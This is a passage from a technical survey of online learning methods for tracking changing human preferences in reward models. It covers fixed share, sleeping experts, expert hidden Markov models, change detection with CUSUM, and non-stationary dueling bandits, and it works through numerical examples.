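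The guarantees are less useful than the rates suggest. As with fixed share over an infinite pool, the exp-concave rate is far too large to be useful with 4,096 features. The convex rate doesn't depend on the number of features, but its constants are large. In Jun and colleagues' proof, combining the copies adds 8√(τ(7 ln t₂ + 5)) to the bound, where τ is the interval's length and t₂ is its end. For losses of at most 1 and an interval ending at comparison 10,000, this term is below the largest possible regret only if the interval is longer than about 4,400 comparisons. The method may work much better in practice, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for a stretch of 2,000.

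Good performance on every interval also doesn't guarantee good performance against a target that moves gradually. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) constructs cases in which a learner has the best possible regret rate on every interval but not against a target that moves by small steps. Short intervals leave many separate regrets to add up, while within long intervals the target moves too far for any fixed choice to match it. The paper also gives a conversion that fixes the problem by running the interval algorithm on a modified loss. Abrupt switches within a pool of experts don't cause this difficulty, because each interval between switches has a single best expert.

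Other recent work relaxes the setting in ways that could help with reward models. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) lets new experts join at any time and bounds the regret against each one while it is active. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) penalizes the learner for changing its decision. Developers face a similar cost if they have to retrain a language model whenever the reward changes.

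### A field test in weather forecasting

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, tested sleeping experts on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations. For each station, they made 1,253 forecasts at each of 18 lead times, ranging from 6 to 84 hours. Seven of their 11 experts were ordinary forecasts that were always awake. Of the other four, two predicted unusually low temperatures and two unusually high ones, so they were bad on average but valuable in a cold spell or a heat wave.

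A standard algorithm soon gave the four biased experts almost no weight. In the new system, they slept by default, and a set of decision trees, retrained before every forecast, predicted the error in the other experts' combined forecast. If the trees predicted that this forecast would be at least 0.5°C too warm, the two cold-biased experts woke up, and if they predicted it would be at least 0.5°C too cold, the two warm-biased experts woke up.

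| | Without sleeping experts | With sleeping experts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square), all forecasts | 1.24°C | 1.21°C |
| Error exceeded 5% of the time, all forecasts | 2.53°C | 2.46°C |
| Typical error, November and December observations within 1°C of freezing | 1.45°C | 1.29°C |
| Typical error, Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | 1.68°C | 1.54°C |

The average gain was small, but the typical error fell significantly for 36% of the pairs of station and lead time and rose significantly for none. The system helped most in difficult conditions. In December 2021, the seven ordinary experts predicted temperatures far too warm for Chamonix, so the standard algorithm's forecasts were too warm as well. The new system activated the cold experts, and its forecasts were much closer to the observed temperatures. At four stations, however, it tended not to reduce large errors.

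The wake-up rule scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The typical error would have been 1.08°C with perfect wake-up decisions, and 0.89°C with experts that made no error whenever they woke. Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that better experts would help more than better wake-up decisions, but the test is biased towards that conclusion because no real expert could be free of error.

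They also tried fixed share, which made the forecasts noisier. They think it suits lasting changes, whereas an expert in their pool might be the best for only a day or a few days. This is a reason to use both methods for reward models, with fixed share for lasting changes in what people want and sleeping experts for differences that come and go with something the developer can observe, such as the topic or the group of raters.

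The learned wake-up rule would be harder to copy for preferences. A thermometer shows the size and direction of a forecast error, but a comparison shows only which response the person chose. If the learner predicts 65% and the true rate is 80%, it takes about 40 comparisons for the gap to reach two standard errors. A system trained on a reward model may also change what people prefer, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather. Waking experts according to labels known in advance is simpler. Earlier forecasters of electricity demand did this with specialists for holidays and seasons.

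## Hidden Markov models of how preferences change

In fixed share, any reward model can take over from any other with equal probability. Real changes in preferences may follow a pattern. People may move gradually from long answers to short ones, return to the same habits every weekend, or change their minds several times in a month and then not for a year. A developer who expects such a pattern can build it into the algorithm.

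A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of unobserved states, each of which depends only on the one before it. Each observation depends only on the current state. Koolen and de Rooij adapt this model to expert advice. In their expert hidden Markov model, each state specifies which expert to rely on for the next prediction, and a transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each state to every other.

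### One step of the forward algorithm

The forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, keeps one weight per state. It predicts with the weighted average and makes the usual loss update after each comparison. The states then pass their weight on according to the transition matrix:

new weight of j = Σᵢ (weight of i after the loss update) × P(i → j)

Take the three reward models from the fixed share example, which give the concise answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the developer thinks that people rarely jump from one extreme to the other:

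| From | To concise | To neutral | To detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Detailed | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The current weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the learner gives the concise answer a probability of 0.65. The person chooses the detailed one.

| | Concise | Neutral | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the comparison | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
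| Probability given to the choice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight after the loss update | 0.343 | 0.429 | 0.229 |
| Weight after the transition | 0.332 | 0.437 | 0.231 |
| Fixed share with α at 0.1, for comparison | 0.341 | 0.414 | 0.244 |

The neutral model's new weight, for example, is 0.343 × 0.09 + 0.429 × 0.90 + 0.229 × 0.09 = 0.437. The neutral model gains more weight than it would under fixed share because it lies between the other two models.

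Exponential weights and fixed share are both special cases. If the transition matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, no weight moves between experts and the algorithm is exponential weights. If the matrix has 1 − α on the diagonal and α/(N − 1) elsewhere, the algorithm is fixed share.

The proof of the tracking bound also works when the starting weight of each sequence of experts is its probability under the model. Every transition structure therefore makes the bound tighter for some sequences and looser for others.

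A full matrix takes N² multiplications per comparison, which is 100 for ten reward models and a million for 1,000. Koolen and de Rooij often avoid this with silent states, which make no predictions and only pass weight on. In fixed share, a single silent state can collect a fraction α of every expert's weight and redistribute it, so the work grows linearly with N.

### What other structures buy

A state can also record more than the current expert:

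| Pattern of change | What a state records | Weights in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or falling rate | Current expert | 10 |
| Rate learned from the data | Expert and number of switches so far | Up to 100,000 |
| Clustered switches | Expert and time since the last switch | Up to 100,000, or about 130 with pruning |
| Small moves along a scale | Current expert | 10 |

**Falling rates.** With a switching rate of 1/t, the bound keeps growing even after the last change. Koolen and de Rooij give a rate that falls slightly faster, roughly as 1/(t × (ln t)²), so the bound depends on when the last switch happened rather than on the length of the stream. In the running example, this bound is about 66 nats, compared with 57 for 1/t. If the stream then continues to a million comparisons without another change, the bound stays at 66, while the one for 1/t rises to 80. Such a rate suits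 changes that come from the experts better than changes that come from people. For example, a small reward model may predict best until there is enough data for a larger one to overtake it for good.

**Clustered switches.** The run-length model replaces the constant switching rate with a probability distribution over the time between switches. If short gaps are fairly likely, a second switch soon after the first adds less to the loss, though the gain is smaller than one might expect. Suppose the best reward model changes 40 times in 10,000 comparisons, in four bursts of ten, with 50 comparisons between the changes in a burst. Fixed share at its best constant rate adds 261 nats for the timing of the switches, while the run-length model, with a general-purpose distribution that Koolen and de Rooij use, adds about 289. The run-length model adds less than fixed share only if the changes within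 a burst are less than about 30 comparisons apart, and following such brief changes is worthwhile only when the reward models disagree strongly.

A developer who knows roughly what the bursts look like can do better by giving each expert a calm state and an unsettled state, with a higher switching rate in the unsettled state. This requires 20 weights and, with ideal rates, reduces the loss due to timing to 239 nats.

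**Ordered experts.** Gradual drift is a stronger case for a special structure. Suppose that the pool contains 101 blends of two reward models, one favouring brevity and the other detail, arranged from all of one to all of the other. A change in preference is then likely to lead to a neighbouring blend. In Koolen and de Rooij's model of parameter drift, the probability of moving δ places in one comparison is

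α^|δ| × (1 − α)/(1 + α)

so a move of two places is α times as likely as a move of one. The regret bound depends only on the total distance travelled. These are the bounds for a preference that moves 60 places during 10,000 comparisons, leaving out the cost of naming the first blend and setting α to its best value in each case:

| | 60 moves of one place | One jump of 60 places |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 643 nats | 15 nats |
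| Parameter drift | 408 nats | 408 nats |

The drift model has a lower bound for gradual moves mainly because it chooses the next blend from two neighbours, which adds 0.7 nats, rather than from 100 alternatives, which adds 4.6. But its bound for an abrupt change is very high. A developer who expects both kinds of change can average the two transition matrices, which adds at most 0.7 nats for each move that only one of them handles well.

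The table overstates the penalty for following gradual drift. Fixed share can skip some blends, and a sequence with a few larger jumps may predict nearly as well with a much smaller penalty. The drift model also averages over many neighbouring paths, which can do much better than any single path, but the bound doesn't include this gain.

Koolen and de Rooij also suggest applying the drift model to the switching rate itself. A developer who runs copies of fixed share at different rates can order them by rate and let weight move between neighbours. If the developer instead combined the copies by exponential weights, as suggested earlier, the learner would respond slowly if a settled population began to change its mind more often.

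### Preferences that come back

After each comparison, fixed share gives the same small weight to a reward model that was right last month and one that has never been right. Bousquet and Warmuth's method stores the weights after each loss update, which they call past posteriors. The new weights are 1 − α times the latest posterior plus α times an average of the earlier ones. If a reward model held nearly all the weight for half of the stream so far, a plain average gives it about α/2, instead of the α/(N − 1) it would get under fixed share.

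This should matter most when a few experts out of a large pool keep returning. Take 1,000 experts, of which two alternate over 20 segments. Naming one of 1,000 experts in each segment costs 20 × ln 1,000, or 138 nats. Naming the pair once costs 13 nats and saying which of the two applies in each segment costs 14, so the total is only about 27. (A stricter count gives 14, because with two experts every switch must lead to the other one.)

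Unfortunately, Bousquet and Warmuth's bound counts the timing of the switches twice, which uses up the saving. With 10,000 comparisons, the full bounds, including the timing of the switches, are:

| Method | Bound in nats | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 276 | 1,000 |
| Past posteriors, averaged equally | 327 | 2,000 |
| Past posteriors, recent ones counting more | 315 | 10 million, or far fewer with an approximation |
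| Fixed share on every pair of experts | 152 | 999,000 |

In this example, the better version of mixing past posteriors has a smaller bound than fixed share only when there are more than about 9,000 experts. The last row is a method that Bousquet and Warmuth credit to Freund, which runs fixed share separately on every possible pair of experts and combines the results by exponential weights. They reject it because it takes too much computation for most uses, but a million weights are manageable here. With three recurring experts, the number of weights rises to about 500 million, and mixing past posteriors becomes more attractive.

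The algorithm may also do better in practice than its bound suggests. Bousquet and Warmuth tested it on artificial data with 20,000 experts, scored by squared error. When three experts took turns being the best over seven segments of 200 rounds, fixed share lost about the same amount after every switch, while the new method recovered faster whenever an earlier expert returned. With ten experts taking turns, the new method still had an advantage when each returned after nearly 2,000 rounds. Averaging past posteriors equally worked about as well as favouring recent ones, although equal averaging has a worse bound.

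Another of their experiments resembles a weekday preference interrupted by a weekend one. One expert was best for stretches of 200 rounds, and a second was best for the 50-round stretches in between. Fixed share couldn't raise the second expert's weight before each short stretch ended, and it did worse than plain exponential weights, which in effect treated the short stretches as noise. With past posteriors, the second expert started each short stretch with more weight than it had at the start of the previous one, and after five short stretches the learner could switch in time.

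Strictly speaking, this method isn't an expert hidden Markov model, because the probability of moving to an expert depends on how well that expert has predicted. If the developer knows what brings a preference back, such as the day of the week, sleeping experts are a simpler option.

### Experts that keep learning

Some experts in the pool may go on training during the run. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, ask what such an expert should learn from while another expert is in favour. If it trains on everything, data that follow a different pattern may confuse it. They consider two alternatives in which an expert learns only from its own segment:

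- A sleeping expert knows how much time has passed but treats the earlier data as unobserved. This would fit a group of users whose tastes go on changing while they are away.
- A frozen expert starts each segment as if nothing had come before. This would fit successive groups of new users, each of which begins by wanting long explanations and gradually comes to prefer short ones.

The choice between training experts on all the data, sleeping and freezing can greatly affect total loss. Koolen and van Erven compared the three on artificial data made of ten segments of 100 outcomes, in which the values rose steadily at one of two rates. They used two experts, one predicting each rate. The differences in total loss were so large that they had to plot the results on a logarithmic scale.

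Koolen and van Erven show that if the experts are themselves hidden Markov models, the learner can cover every possible segment without starting a fresh copy of each expert after every comparison. The sleeping version then runs as fast as ordinary fixed share, as does the freezing version if each expert has finitely many states, and both have the same regret bound as fixed share. The drift model over 101 blends meets these conditions, but a neural network trained by gradient descent does not. For full reward models, the developer therefore still has to start a limited number of copies, as in the restart methods described earlier.

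### A bookkeeping device or a claim about people

So far the transition matrix has only been a way to assign starting weights to sequences of experts. These weights are traditionally read as beliefs about an unknown true sequence. Koolen and de Rooij's *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), an earlier version of their work, calls that reading "tenuous", because experts normally predict the data without generating them, and has the slogan "we do not understand the data". On the paper's view, a matrix that favors small moves gives a better guarantee if people change their minds in small steps and a worse one if they don't, but using it doesn't require believing that they do.

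The same mathematics can also serve as a statistical model of people. The hidden state then represents a real condition of the person, such as being in a hurry, and the transition probabilities describe how people move between conditions. Researchers who use the model this way estimate the transition matrix from data and interpret the states.

This is harder than prediction, because one comparison reveals little about a hidden state. Suppose a person spends half their time in a mode where they choose the concise answer 80% of the time and half in a mode where they choose it 20% of the time. Any single choice looks like a coin toss. Only the order of the choices reveals the modes. Two choices on similar pairs agree 68% of the time if the person stays in one mode, and 50% of the time if they are tossing a coin.

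*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) applied the statistical reading to driving. Its model gives a passenger several preference modes, such as cooperative and competitive, each with its own reward function. The probability of moving to a mode is proportional to an entry in a fixed transition matrix times a factor that depends on what the passenger has just experienced. For example, a passenger whose car has just let another driver cut in may want it to drive more aggressively. To detect such changes, Bıyık showed people a short clip followed by two choices between ways for the drive to continue.

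The method recovered both reward functions for simulated passengers who had two modes, though it learned the transitions more slowly. The results were less clear for ten real people, whose average rewards under the two learned modes differed by only 6–12%, depending on the person. Participants rated drives planned with the learned reward functions significantly higher than drives planned with altered or random ones, but the study didn't compare a two-mode model with a single-mode one. The evidence on whether people switched modes in response to other drivers was inconclusive. Bıyık suggests that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated, and that legal driving leaves little room for the modes to differ.

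Eskandanian and Mobasher (2018), in *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models*, looked for changes in musical taste. They joined pairs of Spotify playlists into sequences averaging about 80 items and tried to locate the join in each. They fitted a hidden Markov model to all the sequences, found the most likely states for each one, and took the most probable change of state as the join.

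| Method | Average error in items |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, two states | 16.3 |
| Hidden Markov model, ten states | 17.1 |
| Cumulative sum | 21.9 |
| Sliding window | 24.2 |
| Random guess | 26.1 |

An error of 16 items is a fifth of the list, even though the task was easier than a real one. Every sequence contained exactly one abrupt change, and the method could use the items after it. Locating the change more accurately also didn't lead to better recommendations. The best recommendations came from a system that split each list with the ten-state model, which was slightly worse at finding the join. The study gives little evidence about how tastes change, because joined playlists don't record one person changing their mind.

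Koolen and de Rooij describe similar ways to look back over a stream of comparisons. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of experts under fixed share, and the forward and backward algorithms give the probability of each expert at each moment, using data from before and after it. Both methods help identify when preferences may have changed, but treating their results as real probabilities of a change means accepting the statistical claim.

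### The price of a wrong matrix

If the transition matrix is used only to weight the experts, a wrong one adds a limited amount of loss. For ordered experts, Koolen and de Rooij bound the extra loss by the number of comparisons times the divergence between the best transition probabilities in hindsight and the ones used. In the drift model, if the ideal α is 0.003, a value ten times too high adds at most 402 nats over 10,000 comparisons, and a value ten times too low adds at most 84. As with fixed share, underestimating how often people change is safer than overestimating it.

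A transition matrix may also have the right switching rate but the wrong probabilities for the destinations. If it gives a switch a hundredth of the probability that fixed share would, that switch adds 4.6 nats more than it would under fixed share. An entry of zero is worse, because the learner can't make that switch directly. A developer can guard against this by reserving a tenth of the probability of switching for a uniform choice among all the other experts. Each expected switch then adds 0.1 nats more than before, and no switch adds over 2.3 nats more than it would under fixed share.

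If the transition matrix is meant to describe people, an error in it leads to false conclusions about them, and no regret bound limits the harm. Suppose a developer is certain that someone is in a mode where they choose the concise answer 80% of the time, and then sees them choose the detailed answer three times in a row. The probability that the person has changed to the opposite mode is about 3% if the developer sets the switching rate at 0.0004, and about 80% if they set it at 0.05. But someone whose preference never changes will still begin a run of three detailed choices at about one comparison in 125, so a system that adapted to each supposed change would often be responding to noise.

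A developer can still use a fitted matrix without relying on it alone. They can run three copies of the learner, one with the fitted matrix, one with fixed share and one with the drift model, and combine their predictions with exponential weights. This adds at most 1.1 nats to the loss of the best copy. If the copy with the fitted matrix does best, the matrix has described the order of people's choices well under the system they were using. But it could be wrong about how their preferences would change under a different system, especially if, as in Bıyık's model, each change depends on what the system has just done.

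## Estimating the detection lag and choosing comparisons that shorten it

Regret bounds don't limit how long the learner keeps relying on an outdated reward model after preferences change. This delay, called the detection lag, is the number of comparisons after the change until the new best expert outweighs the old one. A developer can estimate the lag in advance and often shorten it by choosing which pairs of responses people compare.

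### A formula for the lag

Suppose that people have agreed with one reward model for so long that it holds nearly all the weight. When preferences change, the weight floor in fixed share leaves the new best expert at most about ln((N − 1)/α) nats to make up, where α is the switching rate and N is the number of experts. Each comparison closes the gap by the difference between the two experts' log losses. If this difference averages D nats, then

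lag ≈ ln((N − 1)/α) / D

With ten reward models and α at 0.0004, the numerator is ln 22,500, or 10.0 nats. D depends on how much the experts' predictions differ. If the old expert gives an outcome probability p, the new one gives it 1 − p, and people now choose with the new expert's probabilities, then D is (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Old and new predictions | D in nats | Lag in comparisons | Time at five ratings a week |
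|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.83 | 12 | 2 weeks |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.34 | 30 | 6 weeks |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.081 | 124 | 6 months |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.020 | 500 | Nearly 2 years |

Halving the distance between the predictions roughly quadruples the lag, because each choice then provides less evidence and a smaller majority of choices favours the new expert. Random inconsistency in people's answers also lengthens the lag, because it pulls choice probabilities towards 0.5. The switching rate matters much less. A rate ten times lower adds 2.3 nats to the numerator, which lengthens the lag by 3 comparisons in the first row and 115 in the last. Increasing the pool from 10 experts to 100 adds about as much.

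The formula is only a rule of thumb. In the first row, chance will often move the lag by five comparisons either way. In the last row, the formula overestimates the lag, because when two experts barely differ, the loss update reduces the weaker one's weight so slowly that the share update keeps that weight well above the floor. A finer calculation gives a lag of about 250 comparisons, which is still about a year for someone who gives five ratings a week.

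### Pooling users

A hundred such users supply 500 ratings a week, so if they all changed their minds at once, the learner would detect even the smallest change in the table within about a week. But people rarely change together. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people who have changed, the new expert gains only (2f − 1) × D per comparison. When f is 60%, the lag is five times as long as when everyone changes. When f is 50% or less, the new expert never overtakes the old one, and people who have changed keep receiving answers chosen for those who haven't.

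A compromise is to group users with similar tastes. The thesis *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) includes algorithms that estimate each user's reward function, cluster users whose estimates are close, and use the whole cluster's data to choose the next pair to show. Sharing data helps most when the tastes of everyone in a cluster change together. If only one member's tastes change, only that person's ratings can show that they now belong in a different cluster.

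The developer can also use the pool to help each user's learner detect a change sooner. Suppose that one user in five has recently come to prefer short answers. If the developer moves a fifth of the weight in each remaining user's learner to the expert for short answers, that expert trails the old one by only ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Even if the two experts assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to the same choice, the lag falls from 500 comparisons to about 70. For users who haven't changed, this one-off adjustment adds at most about 0.2 nats of loss.

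### Page's CUSUM and Lorden's bound

Statisticians have a separate theory of this problem, called quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the distribution of a data stream changes, while rarely raising one before. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to industrial quality control. Early control charts judged each measurement by itself, so they were slow to reveal small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. With two reward models, the rule is

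new score = max(0, old score + old expert's loss − new expert's loss)

and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h. With predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the score rises by 1.39 whenever someone chooses against the old expert and falls by 1.39 whenever someone chooses in line with it, but it never goes below zero. The limit at zero does the same job as the weight floor in fixed share.

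*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that with a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(h). Setting h = ln γ therefore gives an average of at least γ comparisons before a false alarm. After a real change, the score climbs by D per comparison, so detection takes about (ln γ)/D comparisons.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as γ becomes large, no method can achieve a worst-case delay shorter than about ln γ / D observations. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains that a false-alarm limit of γ requires ln γ nats of evidence, and each observation supplies D on average. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay.

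Fixed share has the same formula, with (N − 1)/α in place of γ. At a switching rate of 0.0004, it reacts about as fast as a CUSUM set to average at least 22,500 comparisons before a false alarm. This is close to the fastest possible reaction under that limit on false alarms, and fixed share achieves it without being told in advance which of the nine other experts will take over. But any of the nine can take over by mistake, so the average time before a false switch could be as short as 1/α, or 2,500 comparisons.

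### Fast reactions and false switches

The lag depends on the logarithm of the switching rate, but the risk of a false switch rises in direct proportion to it:

| α | Average comparisons before a false switch to a given expert | Lag at 0.8 and 0.2 | Lag at 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | At least 180 | 6 | 260 |
| 0.004 | At least 2,250 | 9 | 385 |
| 0.0004 | At least 22,500 | 12 | 500 |
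| 0.00004 | At least 225,000 | 15 | 615 |

Raising α from 0.0004 to 0.05 roughly halves the lag but allows false switches 125 times as often. Fixed share reverses a false switch by itself as more comparisons arrive, so the damage to its predictions is brief. A false switch does more harm if it triggers the retraining of a language model. (A slow response might also seem to protect against manipulation, but that is a separate question.)

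The guarantee on false switches assumes that the old expert's probabilities are right. Suppose people go from choosing the concise answer 80% of the time to choosing it 20% of the time, but the two reward models are too cautious and predict 0.6 and 0.4. The lag is then 41 comparisons instead of 12. If the models are too confident and predict 0.95 and 0.05, the lag falls to 6, but false switches occur every few hundred comparisons. A CUSUM user can correct for either error by adjusting the threshold. In fixed share, the rescaled copies of each reward model suggested earlier do the same.

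Such rescaling doesn't help if a model is overconfident about some pairs and too cautious about others. Itkin shows that a detector's delay depends on how much of the available information its score captures, and measures the shortfall for software that detects when a language model starts to hallucinate, or generate a false statement. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11–13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses raised the delay to 56–66 tokens. The learned score captured less than a quarter of the information in the data, and recalibrating it didn't help. Reward models predict a different kind of data, but developers should likewise treat the lag formula as optimistic until they have checked it against known changes, such as new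 rater guidelines.

### Turning fixed share into an alarm

*Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts* (Markovich and Puchkin, 2024) combines the two theories. Its algorithm runs exponential weights and fixed share on the same data and subtracts fixed share's total loss from that of exponential weights. The difference stays small until the data change and then grows, and the algorithm reports a change when the difference passes a threshold.

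Their version handles infinitely many experts and squared losses. They prove that, with high probability, the difference grows no faster than the cube of a logarithm before the change and exceeds a lower bound afterwards. They expect this lower bound to grow rapidly if the stretch before the change was long.

The test used smartphone accelerometer data from a person who kept changing activity. Over the seven changes in the test data, the method took 15.4 samples on average to detect a change and raised one false alarm. A version that used Follow the Leading History, the restart method described earlier, took 16.3 samples, and three other detectors took between 18.4 and 25.9. The delays varied by about ten samples from one change to the next, so seven changes are too few to rank the methods with the closest averages.

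A developer who already runs fixed share on a pool of reward models can add this alarm with little extra computation, since exponential weights uses the same predictions. Under log loss, if exponential weights gives the true probabilities, the chance that fixed share's lead ever reaches the 4.6-nat threshold is at most 1%. With predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the alarm would sound after about 19 comparisons, 12 for fixed share to switch and the rest for its lead to build up. The fixed-share weights can follow people's choices freely while the developer waits for the alarm before starting anything expensive.

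### Waiting for labels and for retraining

The lag formula counts comparisons that the learner has already received. Judgements may arrive late, especially if raters wait to see how an answer turned out. Even after the learner has switched, a language model trained on the old reward keeps its old habits until the next training run. Suppose that labels take a week to arrive and the developer retrains the language model every three months:

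| Source of delay | 1,000 pooled comparisons a day | One user, five ratings a week |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for labels | 7 days | 7 days |
| Detection lag of 500 comparisons | Half a day | 700 days |
| Average wait for retraining | 45 days | 45 days |

For the pooled stream, the detection lag is about 1% of the total delay, so tuning α to save a few hundred comparisons would barely shorten it. The developer could instead retrain more often or, without retraining, use the current weights to choose among several responses from the existing language model. For the single user, almost all the delay comes from a lack of ratings.

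Delayed labels can also bias the weights. If the quickest raters differ from the others, the first labels to arrive will be unrepresentative, and the weights may move before the rest come in. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) addresses the case where the length of the delay is unknown.

### When the pairs reveal nothing

Suppose one reward model favours long answers and another favours short ones, but they agree about everything else. If raters see only pairs of equal length, the two models make identical predictions and incur identical losses, so D is zero and the lag is infinite. No algorithm can detect a switch between the two models from these pairs, because the raters' choices are equally likely under either model.

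The share update still moves the weights toward equality when the comparisons contain no evidence, which could look like learning. With ten experts and α at 0.0004, it halves the old favourite's lead over each of the others in about 1,560 such comparisons.

The regret bound covers only the pairs that people judge, so it does not account for errors on other pairs. During reinforcement learning, the language model may produce answers of very different lengths, and the reward model then has to rank kinds of pairs that no rater has judged recently. Training can also make useful comparisons rare. A language model rewarded for long answers will tend to write two long answers to every prompt, so raters get few chances to show a new preference for short ones.

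Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, study detectors that can choose what to observe, such as a surveillance system that can point its sensors at only a few places at a time. Lorden's bound still applies, with D now taken from the most informative choice available. If no choice reveals the change, no procedure can detect it efficiently. Their own procedure has three parts:

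1. Use a window of recent observations to estimate what the data would look like after a change.
2. Choose the observation that would best distinguish this new state from the old one, and add the result to a CUSUM score.
3. Occasionally choose an observation at random, in case the estimate is wrong.

The random choices matter because an observation that reveals one change may not reveal another. In the surveillance example, watching the first location can't show whether something has happened at the second or the third. Exploring at random for a constant fraction ε of the time lengthens the delay by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ε). Veeravalli and colleagues show that exploration can instead become increasingly rare, so that the proportional increase in delay vanishes as the permitted false alarm rate goes to zero.

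For reward models, each observation is a pair of responses. The developer can generate many candidate pairs, run the pool of experts on all of them, and send raters the pairs on which the leading expert disagrees most with the expert that has done best recently. Suppose the old and new experts predict 0.8 and 0.2 on one random pair in 20 and agree on the rest. The lag is then about 240 comparisons with random pairs and 12 with chosen ones. For the single user who gives five ratings a week, the lag falls from about 11 months to about two weeks.

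Choosing pairs this way has two drawbacks. Reward models may disagree most about strange responses that none of them can judge, so the selection should exclude pairs unlike anything in their training data. The learner's average loss on the chosen pairs also no longer reflects its performance in ordinary use. Choosing a tenth of the comparisons at random solves the second problem, supplies the exploration, and lengthens the lag by only about 11%.

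### Dueling bandits when preferences change

A bad response does little harm when shown to a paid rater, but it may annoy or mislead a user. Choosing which pairs to show users is therefore a dueling bandit problem. In each round, the learner shows two of K options, such as K versions of a language model, and observes only which one the person prefers.

Regret now measures how much worse the shown options are than the current best one, usually the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option more than half the time. If the winner would beat the two shown options 70% and 60% of the time, the regret for that round is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the winner with itself, which gives no information about whether preferences have changed. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) also studies weak regret, which counts only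 the better of the two options. That suits a user who takes the better answer and ignores the other, and it lets the learner test a challenger against the favourite without adding regret.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) adapts fixed share to this setting. Two copies of a bandit version of exponential weights each pick an option, and each copy earns a reward when its option wins. Each copy also makes a share update after every round. If preferences stay constant within each of S stretches, regret over T rounds with K options grows as √(SKT), ignoring logarithms. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can have a better rate.

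Counting stretches makes no sense for gradual drift, so Saha and Gupta use the total variation V, which takes the largest change in any pair's choice probability from each round to the next and adds these changes up. A probability that slides from 0.8 to 0.2 contributes 0.6, however many steps it takes. Regret then grows as V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is the best possible rate. With ten options and 10,000 comparisons, this formula gives about 840 for a single such slide. If the slide took 1,000 steps, the formula for stretches would give about 10,000, twice the largest possible regret.

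To get the best rates, the developer must tune this algorithm using S or V, which are usually unknown. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes this requirement. Its algorithm drops options that have clearly lost, but brings them back at random times for trials of varying length. It restarts when no good options are left. Its rate depends on how often the winner changes, so a reversal between two unpopular options does not worsen it.

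A more obvious approach is to monitor every pair for changes. Kolpaczki and colleagues reserve some rounds to cycle through all the pairs, and restart the learner when the results in the first and second halves of any pair's window differ too much. Ten options form 45 pairs. If the learner reserves a tenth of its comparisons for monitoring, filling a window of 20 results for every pair takes 9,000 comparisons in total, nearly all of those in the running example. A pool of reward models avoids most of these comparisons, since each choice tests every model's prediction.

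Some options are continuous, such as the weights on helpfulness and brevity in a combined reward. The method in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) shows people the results of two nearby settings and treats each choice as a rough estimate of which direction is better. Its regret grows as T^(3/4) when the best setting is fixed, and faster the further that setting moves, but the learner doesn't need to know the distance in advance. The method requires small differences in quality to shift the choice probability proportionally, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. Learning is slow because nearby settings produce similar answers, so, as before, each choice reveals little.

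### Which changes can a learner track?

Even a change of winner may be unimportant if the new winner is only slightly better or soon loses its place. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a stricter measure, which counts a shift only once every option has done badly over some interval since the last counted shift. An option does badly over n rounds if it accumulates regret of at least √(K × n), where K is the number of options. With ten options, this is an average of 0.32 per round over 100 rounds or 0.1 over 1,000, so a brief change must be severe to count.

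They ask whether a learner can achieve a regret of about √(K × L × T) without knowing L, the number of stretches between significant shifts. The answer depends on two conditions on the choice probabilities. Write the margin of one option over another as its probability of winning minus 0.5. For any options A, B and C, ranked in that order:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: A's margin over C is at least as large as A's margin over B and B's margin over C.
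- The stochastic triangle inequality: A's margin over C is no larger than those two margins added together.

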